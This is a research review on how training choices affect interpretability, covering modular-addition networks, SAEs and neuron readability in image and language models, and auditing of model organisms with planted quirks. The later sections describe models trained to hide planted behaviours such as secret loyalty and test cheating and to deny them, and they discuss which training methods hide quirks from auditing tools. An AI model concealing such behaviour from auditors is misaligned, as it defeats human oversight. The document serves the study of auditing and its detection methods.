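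If an analyst who had worked out a clock network assumed that a pizza network worked the same way, several checks would seem to confirm it. Both networks' embeddings form circles, with a few prominent frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in a pizza network, the clock's formula still explained about 75% of the variation in its scores, compared with 99% for the pizza's formula. An analyst who tested only the clock's formula could take it for a correct but noisy explanation, because 75% is not far below the share that a sum of cosines explained in Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks.

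The analyst would look for the decisive step in the attention layer, but in a pizza network it happens in the neurons that follow. A linear probe could also mislead the analyst. In an ideal clock, the attention layer's output contains cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) directly, so a probe would recover it perfectly. In an ideal pizza, the coordinates of the midpoint have zero correlation with this quantity over all input pairs, so the probe would recover nothing. The analyst might then conclude that the layer has no information about the answer, although the direction of the midpoint's line identifies the answer.

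An analyst relying on the clock explanation would also not expect a damaged network to fail on particular pairs of inputs. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91% and the clock network 100%.

### Are the two algorithms really one?

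McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clock, pizza and ordinary feedforward networks all carry out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates close together on its circle, and only the correct answer belongs to every group.

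They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that with five random frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and has at least a 90% chance of beating every other answer by more than 0.5. They also fitted simple waves to the first-layer neurons of all three kinds of network. Replacing neurons with these waves usually left accuracy at 100% across many training settings.

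This result concerns how a network combines its frequencies, which clocks and pizzas were already known to do in the same way. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can compute the same features. Their explanation therefore describes the overall strategy of both networks, but it does not show which component to patch or which inputs will fail first.

McCracken and colleagues also found that feedforward networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learned nearly every available frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus. Networks with a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings learned only a handful, and the researchers could not explain why. A tool that searches for a few prominent frequencies would suit only the networks that learn few of them.

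Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the distinction more directly. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′),

where the phases φ and φ′ differ between neurons. If φ = φ′ in every neuron with a given frequency, the inputs to these neurons depend only on *E*ₐ + *E*_b and form a disc, like the pizza's midpoints. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs form a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. Neither case produces the clock's circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, they found mostly discs both with constant attention and with full attention. A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also had a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

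Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures using every combination of inputs and answer. The values for networks with constant and full attention overlapped, so neither measure could classify every network. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two groups were still 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance, while the most dissimilar architectures were about 1.3 apart on each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call both distances small in the text, but label the first a very strong difference in the accompanying table. With full attention, a few neurons also contained a term that depends on *a* + *b*, as expected from the clock algorithm. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

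They compared only the two ends of the attention scale and used different learning rates and weight decay at each end, so they did not repeat the sweep. Their results are strong evidence against a border between two entirely separate algorithms, but networks still differ in how much they rely on products of their inputs. The disc describes what enters the neurons, but it does not explain why Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks failed so differently when circles were removed, which was part of the original evidence.

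### How training selects an algorithm

Levine identifies a general safety problem: several algorithms can fit the training data equally well, and researchers don't know which one a network has learned. His example is networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the ways of reordering five cards. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. Trained networks use only some of a group's irreducible representations, and the selection varies with the random seed. For addition modulo 59, the selection is from 29 frequencies. Researchers find out which representations a network uses only by examining it after training, and Levine lists predicting the selection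 as an open problem.

Researchers disagree even about the role of these representations. Chughtai and colleagues extended the Fourier explanation to other groups and proposed that networks multiply the representation matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up for reorderings and found no evidence of this multiplication. In its account, the networks track cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. The number of cosets that elements share correlates with the quantity that matrix multiplication would produce, so the outputs can appear to support matrix multiplication even when the networks are tracking cosets.

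Theory can partly predict which frequencies a network learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks in which every neuron ends up with a single frequency. They prove, for a simplified version, that a neuron's frequencies compete during training and that the random starting weights determine the result, because the neuron keeps the frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best match between its input and output phases.

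However, this does not always hold. Memana (2026) proves in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a ReLU neuron trained alone has a positive probability of switching off permanently with its weights spread over several frequencies. One neuron can't learn the whole addition table, so this result does not contradict He and colleagues' findings on wide networks.

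The random seed can also change the size of a circuit. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks with 100% accuracy. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time. The test patches the activations of a few units and checks whether the network's answer changes accordingly. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

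Levine worries mainly that two equally accurate networks may behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. Modular addition has no such inputs. The addition table modulo 59 has 3,481 entries, and a clock network and a pizza network can both get every one right. An auditor who checked every answer still could not tell which algorithm a network uses. The auditor would have to examine the scores or gradients, or remove part of the network and see which sums fail.

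## Image models trained with different weight decay and architecture

Nobody knows what algorithm an image classifier should learn, so researchers can't check a tool against a known answer as they can for modular addition. They rely on indirect measures, such as how many atoms a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses, or whether a person can tell what a neuron responds to. A 2026 study of vision transformers and a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire both report large differences in these measures between networks trained on the same task. The study attributes the differences to weight decay, while the essay attributes them to architecture and weak tools.

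### A threshold in small vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a study from the ICML machine-learning conference, trained 64 small vision transformers with varied hyperparameters on traffic signs, then trained SAEs on their activations. Weight decay affected the SAEs' behaviour more than any other hyperparameter did.

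One measure of success was cross-entropy recovery. The researcher replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the network still classifies images. The usual formula is

(*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*₀),

where *L*₀ is the network's normal loss, *L*_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and *L*_zero is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 0.1, 0.3 and 2.1, the recovery is 0.9. Despite the name, a high value does not mean that the atoms match true features. In the deep layers, recovery was higher when the SAE had fewer dead atoms and its atoms each responded to a single kind of input.

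The researchers also ran a matched sweep of weight decay and found a sharp threshold near 0.01. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of atoms below this threshold but used a diverse set above it. They conclude that weight decay shapes the geometry of the activations, which determines whether sparse methods find meaningful structure.

The abstract does not report the number of weight decay values in the sweep, the number of random seeds, or the networks' accuracy on each side of the threshold. It also gives no figure for the diversity of atoms, which would be the natural order parameter. If the sweep tested only 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, a gradual change could look like a step. If the networks below the threshold were less accurate, they may have learned fewer features, in which case the SAEs would correctly find few. The number of seeds matters because, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders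 with Weight Regularization* notes, an SAE's features can vary substantially from one seed to another.

The threshold may also depend on the length of training. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for vision transformers, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the update from the data, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Over *T* steps at a constant learning rate, decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of about exp(−ηλ*T*). With η = 0.001 and 20,000 steps, decay removes 2% of the weight at λ = 0.001, 18% at λ = 0.01 and 86% at λ = 0.1. Training ten times longer at λ = 0.001 would also remove 18%. If the threshold moved in this way, it would resemble the false border in Bal's sweep of toy models, which disappeared with longer training.

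A single dominant direction in the activations, like those Delisle and Tan found in language models, may explain this result. If every image had a large component along the same direction, every image might activate the same few atoms. Removing that direction before training the SAEs would test this. A change of scale is a less likely explanation, because weak weight decay tends to leave larger activations, which should allow an SAE with a fixed penalty to use more atoms, but the study found less variety.

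### From InceptionV1 to ConvNeXt

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that researchers used in much of the early work on interpretability. One of its neurons became a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, in this case cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Many researchers blamed superposition, and this was one reason they turned to SAEs. Cammarata helped establish that explanation as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that presented the cat and car neuron, but he now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was wrong.

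His main evidence is a comparison between architectures. With "ordinary improvements" to the design, and no change in model size or training data, he found 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), the improved network was a ConvNeXt, a modern design with residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can pass a layer without the layer reproducing it. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, and Cammarata believes that architectural problems of this kind made its later layers overflow. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable.

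ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in more than its residual connections, so the comparison does not show which change caused the improvement. The two models may also have been trained differently. The standard recipe for ConvNeXt uses AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05, which is above the threshold in the vision-transformer study. If Cammarata used that recipe for ConvNeXt and an older one for InceptionV1, weight decay could account for some of the improvement.

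### How Cammarata judged the neurons

Researchers often study a neuron in an image model by synthesizing an image that activates it as strongly as possible, but this can mislead them. InceptionV1 was trained on so many images of dogs and cats that the synthesized images tended to include fur and whiskers even when the neuron responded to something else.

高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes two changes Cammarata's team made. They constrained the synthesis so that the image activated the network as real photographs do. They also examined both the images that activate each neuron most and those that suppress it most. The cat and car neuron turned out to respond to V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

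The team also re-examined a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had presented this circuit as an example of superposition. They thought the network was storing the car feature in unrelated neurons for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. After tracing gradients and removing connections, his team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including dogs and cars.

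Cammarata still found messy deep layers when he retrained the original InceptionV1, so better tools do not explain the whole improvement, and the contrast with ConvNeXt is at least partly a difference between the networks. However, "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and a person who expects to find a common theme can usually think of one. A V shape is a convincing explanation because it also predicts responses to flames and water jets. The evidence for the 99% figure would be stronger if raters had predicted each neuron's responses to new images without knowing which network it came from.

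### Is superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Cammarata proposes an alternative he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches into related ones as the neuron develops. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final set of inputs looks arbitrary to someone who has not seen the intermediate steps.

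To see what happens when a network has too few neurons, he reduced an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual path around it, so everything had to pass through those 10 neurons. The neurons should have become unreadable if the network had packed unrelated features together, but each took on a broader role instead. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

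This is evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer, but the theory of superposition does not predict packing everywhere. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, superposition appeared when features were rarely active. Curves are common in photographs, so the theory might also predict a few broad curve detectors. Compressing a layer that represents many rare objects would be a harder test.

Readable neurons do not rule out superposition either. In the toy models, two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If that dimension is a neuron, its positive and negative poles each have one clear role, even though the network stores twice as many features as it has neurons. Cammarata's count for language models treats each pole separately, so neurons with this form of superposition would count as clean.

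SAEs have produced conflicting evidence on InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the early layers found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set visible in single neurons, and split some neurons with several roles into more specific features. But according to 高, Cammarata's team found that their SAE features responded to several times as wide a range of inputs as the original neurons. That could mean the network doesn't use superposition, or that the SAEs failed. Plascencia's SAEs missed nearly all of the features he had planted, so a poor SAE result is weak evidence about whether a network uses superposition.

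### Readable neurons and complex behaviour

Cammarata extends his argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two results are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria differ. He also cautions that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job.

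A test on 200 randomly chosen neurons gives a better idea of how well the explanations work. AI agents wrote new texts from descriptions of the neurons. Among the descriptions that could be assessed, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of similar texts meant not to activate it.

Several researchers doubt that this brings the field much closer to understanding whole models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises replies that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says the field can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does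 not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata himself accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Later experiments quantified this disagreement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. For each token, they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random texts. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have unrelated roles.

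A small percentage can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of standard models tested. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, an analyst would have to combine a very long list of labels into an explanation. The count may overstate the difficulty, because it covers everything the model needs to predict a token, and an explanation of one behaviour might need far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with finding small, accurate circuits made of neurons.

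Facts are an intermediate case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

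Auditors care more about whether readable neurons help them find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had added by further training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is evidence that neurons are useful in practice, at least when the auditor can compare the altered model with the original.

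### An experiment to separate the explanations

The vision-transformer study and Cammarata's essay could both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose we rotate a layer's activations. If we rotate an SAE's encoder and atoms in the same way, its code, reconstruction error and sparsity penalty stay the same. But each neuron is one coordinate of the activations, so the rotation can turn readable neurons into mixtures. An SAE can therefore work well on a network whose neurons are unreadable. The reverse is also possible if a dominant direction disrupts the SAE.

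The vision transformers also had residual connections, as is standard, but their SAEs reused the same few atoms at low weight decay. Residual connections alone are therefore not enough to make SAEs work well. This result does not show whether the individual neurons of those networks were readable.

An experiment could vary both suspected causes, weight decay and architecture. Researchers would train four kinds of network of similar size on the same images: the original InceptionV1, InceptionV1 with only residual connections added, ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer. They would train each kind with six values of weight decay and five seeds per value, for a total of 120 networks. All would use the same optimizer and training length, and the main comparisons would include only networks with similar accuracy on new images.

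The researchers would then apply the same tools to every network. Raters who did not know which network a neuron came from would predict its responses to new images, once with the older visualizations and once with the improved ones. The researchers would also use SAEs to measure the diversity of atoms, with and without the dominant direction. They would include untrained networks to estimate how often raters find a plausible pattern by chance.

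If weight decay is the main cause, readability and atom diversity should both change at similar values of weight decay in all four architectures. If residual connections are the main cause, adding them to InceptionV1 should make its last layer readable at every value of weight decay. If the older tools were the cause, the improved visualizations should make the neurons of the original InceptionV1 about as predictable as those of ConvNeXt. The causes might also interact. If residual connections make neurons readable only when weight decay is strong enough, for example, varying one setting at a time could miss the effect.

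## Language models with the same planted behaviour, trained in different ways

Researchers can control what there is to find in a language model by planting a behaviour in it. They usually make such a model, called a model organism, by narrow fine-tuning, in which a finished chat model is trained further on data about a single behaviour. Interpretability tools have done well on these models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much of this success depends on how the behaviour was planted. They trained 61 model organisms by seven methods, made 96 more by training models to imitate an existing organism, and applied the same tools to them.

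### Three quirks and seven training methods

Each planted behaviour, or quirk, consists of a trigger and a reaction. One group of models holds eight false beliefs about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450 °F and that a hot cake should go straight into the freezer. Another group favours Italian dishes in conversations about food, and a third mentions submarines in ones about military matters. Szablewski and colleagues planted these deliberately harmless quirks in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two models with about a billion parameters each. OLMo's developers have published its entire training pipeline, so outsiders can repeat a stage of its training with altered data.

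Three kinds of training data can carry a quirk. Transcripts are example answers that the model learns to imitate. Synthetic documents are invented news articles, advertisements and similar texts in which the quirk is an established fact. Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The method that uses them, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

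−log σ(β[log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))]),

where π(*y*₊) and π(*y*₋) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, π₀ gives the same probabilities before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In these experiments the two answers differed mainly in whether they showed the quirk.

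Szablewski and colleagues used each kind of data alone and mixed one to one with ordinary data, which gives six methods. All six add a stage of training to a finished model. The seventh, integrated preference training, repeats a preference stage of about 378,000 pairs, of which 1.2 to 2.4% contain the quirk. This method is closer than the others to how a commercial model might acquire an unwanted behaviour.

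A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to interpret for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models in each group showed their quirk about equally often on 435 trigger prompts. In OLMo, the cake beliefs appeared in 23 to 31% of answers, the Italian preference in 9 to 15% and the submarines in 75 to 81%. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared at most 1% of the time. The team left out the submarine models trained on documents because a language model could partly guess the quirk in the OLMo versions from ordinary answers.

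Matching the behaviour meant other settings had to differ. One OLMo model with the Italian quirk trained on 224 documents, while its integrated counterpart trained on all 378,301 preference pairs. A difference between two methods may therefore come from the learning rate or the amount of training as well as the kind of data.

### How the four tools work

In the main experiments, all four tools read the difference between two models' activations on the same text,

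δ = *h*_organism − *h*_reference,

where the reference is an earlier version of the model without the quirk.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researcher adds an activation vector *v* from the studied model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

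*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

The oracle receives only the direction of *v*, because *v* is divided by its length. The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, classifies texts, or predicts the words before or after the point where the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that hint at a secret word but never say it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations.

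*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the text behind an activation and answer from that text alone. Szablewski and colleagues reduced this risk by taking activations from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks and asking only general questions. A second language model, the investigator, read 250 of the oracle's descriptions at a time and guessed the quirk, and a judge marked the guess. To estimate false positives, the researchers also marked guesses against the wrong quirk. The estimated false-positive rate was at most about 6%, and nearly all of these errors came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

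For steering, they averaged δ over 10,000 chat exchanges and added the result to the organism's activations while it answered harmless requests, such as telling a story. An investigator compared the steered and unsteered answers, and a grader scored the investigator's guess from 1 to 5. The approach comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which used it to steer a model that held false beliefs about cake. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model gave baking instructions.

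The two lenses turn activations into words. A language model normally does this only at the end, where it multiplies the last layer's activation by a matrix *W*_U to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

softmax(*W*_U norm(*h*)).

This assumes that the earlier layer represents words in the same directions as the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for changes between layers. It first multiplies *h* by a matrix *J*, the average of

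∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_*t*

over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions with *t*′ at or after *t*. The matrix estimates how a small change in the earlier activation usually affects the final activations, including those for later words. If *J* is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens.

Szablewski and colleagues applied both lenses to δ and added up the probabilities of the quirk-related words among the top 100. The judge who picked out these words knew the quirk, so a high score means that the words were visible, but an auditor would still have to recognise their significance.

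### Large differences at equal strength

Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average for the trained models, but only 16.3% for the students. Szablewski and colleagues gave each student its quirk by training a clean model on a teacher organism's answers to prompts. Teacher and student always came from different model families, because a model can pass hidden traits to a copy of itself even through unrelated text.

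| How the model acquired its quirk | Average success with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
| Student of a teacher with integrated preference training | 4.8% |

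These figures use whichever of two layers gave the better result for each model. An auditor could not pick the better layer without knowing the quirk, so success in practice would probably be lower. At a success rate of 5%, a failed search is almost no evidence that a model lacks a quirk.

Integrated preference training gave the lowest or second-lowest score with oracles and steering in essentially every group, although Italian food was an exception with the logit lens. Students of preference-trained teachers are at least as hard to read and take much less compute to train. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end processors, while the methods that add a stage afterwards took about half an hour on one.

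All the students learned by imitating transcripts, including those with preference-trained teachers. The preference objective therefore can't be the direct reason that these students are hard to read, and the cause is probably something in the text they learned from. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style, whereas a teacher expresses the quirk in its normal style.

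One result fits this explanation poorly. Some teachers had no quirk training and only followed an instruction to show the quirk. Their students were easier to read than most, even though these teachers also used their normal style. The comparison is imperfect, because the instructed teachers and some of their students showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts.

Preference training may also change a model less. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases and found that DPO kept a model closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did. An oracle receives every vector at the same strength, so a smaller change could hide a quirk from it only if the quirk also made up a smaller part of that change.

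The lenses gave equally large differences, but the order of the methods depended on the layer. The table shows the average total probability of submarine-related words in the OLMo models, using the logit lens on δ:

| Training method | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference training, mixed data | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference training, quirk data only | 0.101 | 0.208 |
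| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 0.003 | 0.687 |

Training on transcripts alone produced the least readable model at one layer and by far the most readable at the next. A researcher's conclusion about which method hides a quirk could therefore reverse depending on which of the two layers they tested.

### Data source, base model and reference model

Szablewski and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They replaced the submarine data, which they had adapted from existing datasets, with newly generated prompts and answers. The quirk appeared about as often as before, but the new models were generally harder to read. The size of the difference varied, and the ranking of the methods changed. The researchers did not identify which property of the data was responsible.

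The base model also affected the ranking. OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for the Italian quirk but quite different ones for the cake quirk. Shuffling the training data made little difference across three runs of each method, so data order is unlikely to explain the gaps between methods. However, the repeated runs covered only the cake quirk, which the tools read poorly in most models, and scores close to zero have little room to vary.

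Removing the reference model had the largest effect on the lenses. For the OLMo model with the highest score in the table above, the total probability fell from 0.687 to about 0.00001 when the logit lens read the organism's activations directly. Oracles also did worse without a reference in the cases where they had worked well with one. For the Italian quirk, the oracles' scores became roughly the same for every training method, so the large differences between methods appeared only in δ.

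Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference that would isolate an unwanted behaviour. But a distant reference can still be useful. Minder and colleagues compared organisms with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model and found no significant loss, even though δ then also contained all the effects of chat training. They tested this on models trained only on documents about false facts, and such training leaves an unusually strong trace.

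SAEs did worse than the other tools. Szablewski and colleagues applied a published SAE to 12 Gemma organisms and counted how many of the atoms that changed most had labels related to the quirk. On general prompts, only one organism scored above the noise level, and only slightly. On military prompts, all five submarine organisms scored above it. The SAE was therefore useful mainly to someone who already knew the quirk's topic.

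### Does mixing in ordinary data hide a quirk?

Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary data into the training data reliably weakens the trace of a quirk. In their account, the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. When they replaced the activations along δ with those of the original model, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixed training should discourage this constant signal, because it makes predictions worse on text about anything else.

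They tested the idea by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary texts to a fixed set of 40,000 documents about false facts. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. When there were as many ordinary texts as false-fact documents, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic.

Szablewski and colleagues found no such pattern. They compared eight pairs of OLMo organisms, each with one organism trained on quirk data alone and the other on an equal mixture. With mixing, the oracle's success fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. For students, mixing lowered success by 17 percentage points when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 10 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

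Minder and colleagues held the amount of quirk data constant, so mixing in other data could also weaken the quirk itself. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of other data removed the trace, but the model also believed the false facts less. Szablewski and colleagues instead held the behaviour constant, which often required more training on the quirk. For the cake beliefs in OLMo, preference training took 13,504 examples with mixing, about half of them with the quirk, and 2,688 without. The mixed model therefore saw about two and a half times as much quirk data, which could have restored part of the trace. This explanation is supported by Minder and colleagues' finding that training on fewer quirk documents weakens the trace.

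It can't account for everything, because two of their three models lost much of the trace while their false beliefs weakened only a little. The amount of training may matter too. Their organisms learned from 40,000 documents, while those of Szablewski and colleagues learned from at most 1,440 and so may have had less overfitting for the ordinary data to remove. About 36% of the ordinary chat data in the newer study were duplicates, so it may have diluted the quirk less than more varied data would.

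The effect of mixing also depends on the tool, so a mixture that hides a quirk from one tool may leave it visible to another. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores for each token instead of their activations. At every mixture from quirk data alone to twice as much ordinary data as quirk data, it found more relevant words than the method of Minder and colleagues and gave an investigator better results.

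### The same comparison in a larger model

*AuditBench*, a benchmark of larger models with planted behaviours, shows that how a model is trained can determine whether a tool helps at all. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and invented citations. They planted each one with either transcripts or documents, then trained the model not to confess, using either supervised training on answers that conceal the behaviour or KTO, which also trains against answers that confess. Applying the four combinations to each behaviour produced 56 models.

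An AI agent questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded on 51.3% of runs with document-trained models that had supervised concealment training, but only 22.2% with transcript-trained models that had KTO concealment training.

For document-trained models with supervised concealment training, tools that read or modify activations raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For the corresponding transcript-trained models, success stayed at about 34%. After KTO, the same tools reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a noisy tool can send the agent after false leads and take time away from questions that would have worked.

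These figures depend on more than how readable the models are. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviour across training methods. They also developed their tools on 12 models that all had supervised concealment training, so tuning the tools on these easier models could explain some of the decline under KTO. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For one model that cheats on programming tests, an SAE returned features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

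Document-trained models were clearly easier to audit in AuditBench, while Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the training methods. One reason may be that the AuditBench documents describe evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour, whereas those of Szablewski and colleagues mostly convey the quirk indirectly. Even "trained on documents" is therefore too broad a description of a training regime.

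### A sweep that could locate a threshold

The seven training methods are categories with no natural order, so Szablewski and colleagues could find large differences in readability but could not locate a threshold. The share of training data that carries the quirk is continuous, but their preference-trained models have shares of only 100%, about 50% and 1 to 2%. The models with the lowest shares also started from a different stage of training, so these three points do not form a proper series.

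The mixing experiment by Minder and colleagues comes closest to a sweep. The trace in Llama 3.2 1B fell to the baseline between 100% quirk data and about 91%, the first mixture they tried. They took no measurements in between, so the drop could be a jump or a steep slope.

A better experiment would start every run from the same checkpoint and use preference data with quirk shares of 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 and 1.6%. Researchers would keep the learning rate fixed and train until all the models showed the quirk equally often. Five data orders per share and three model sizes would require 105 model organisms. Researchers would choose the layers and the oracle's questions in advance, and measure false positives with control models trained on the same mixtures without the quirk. Repeating part of the sweep at a second quirk rate would show whether any threshold depends on the strength of the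 behaviour.

The sweep should record both the oracle's success rate and a graded measure, such as the probability a lens gives to quirk-related words. An investigator's guess is either right or wrong, so a signal that fades gradually could look like a sudden failure once it becomes too weak to support the right guess. Further runs at each model size would then fill in the range where either measure falls fastest.

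Smaller shares of quirk data also require longer training. A model that sees 2,688 quirk examples at a share of 100% would need about 172,000 examples in total to see as many at 1.6%. A drop in readability could therefore come from the extra training instead of the dilution. Researchers could test this by training some models on the quirk data first, then on as much ordinary data as the mixed models saw, and checking again how often the quirk appears. If these models were as hard to read as the mixed ones, the share of quirk data at each step would not be the cause.

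## Signs of the regime in the training run

A sweep of a hundred models can locate a threshold, but an auditor usually has only one model to examine. If the developer shares the training settings, the logs or some checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), the auditor can look for signs of the regime in them.

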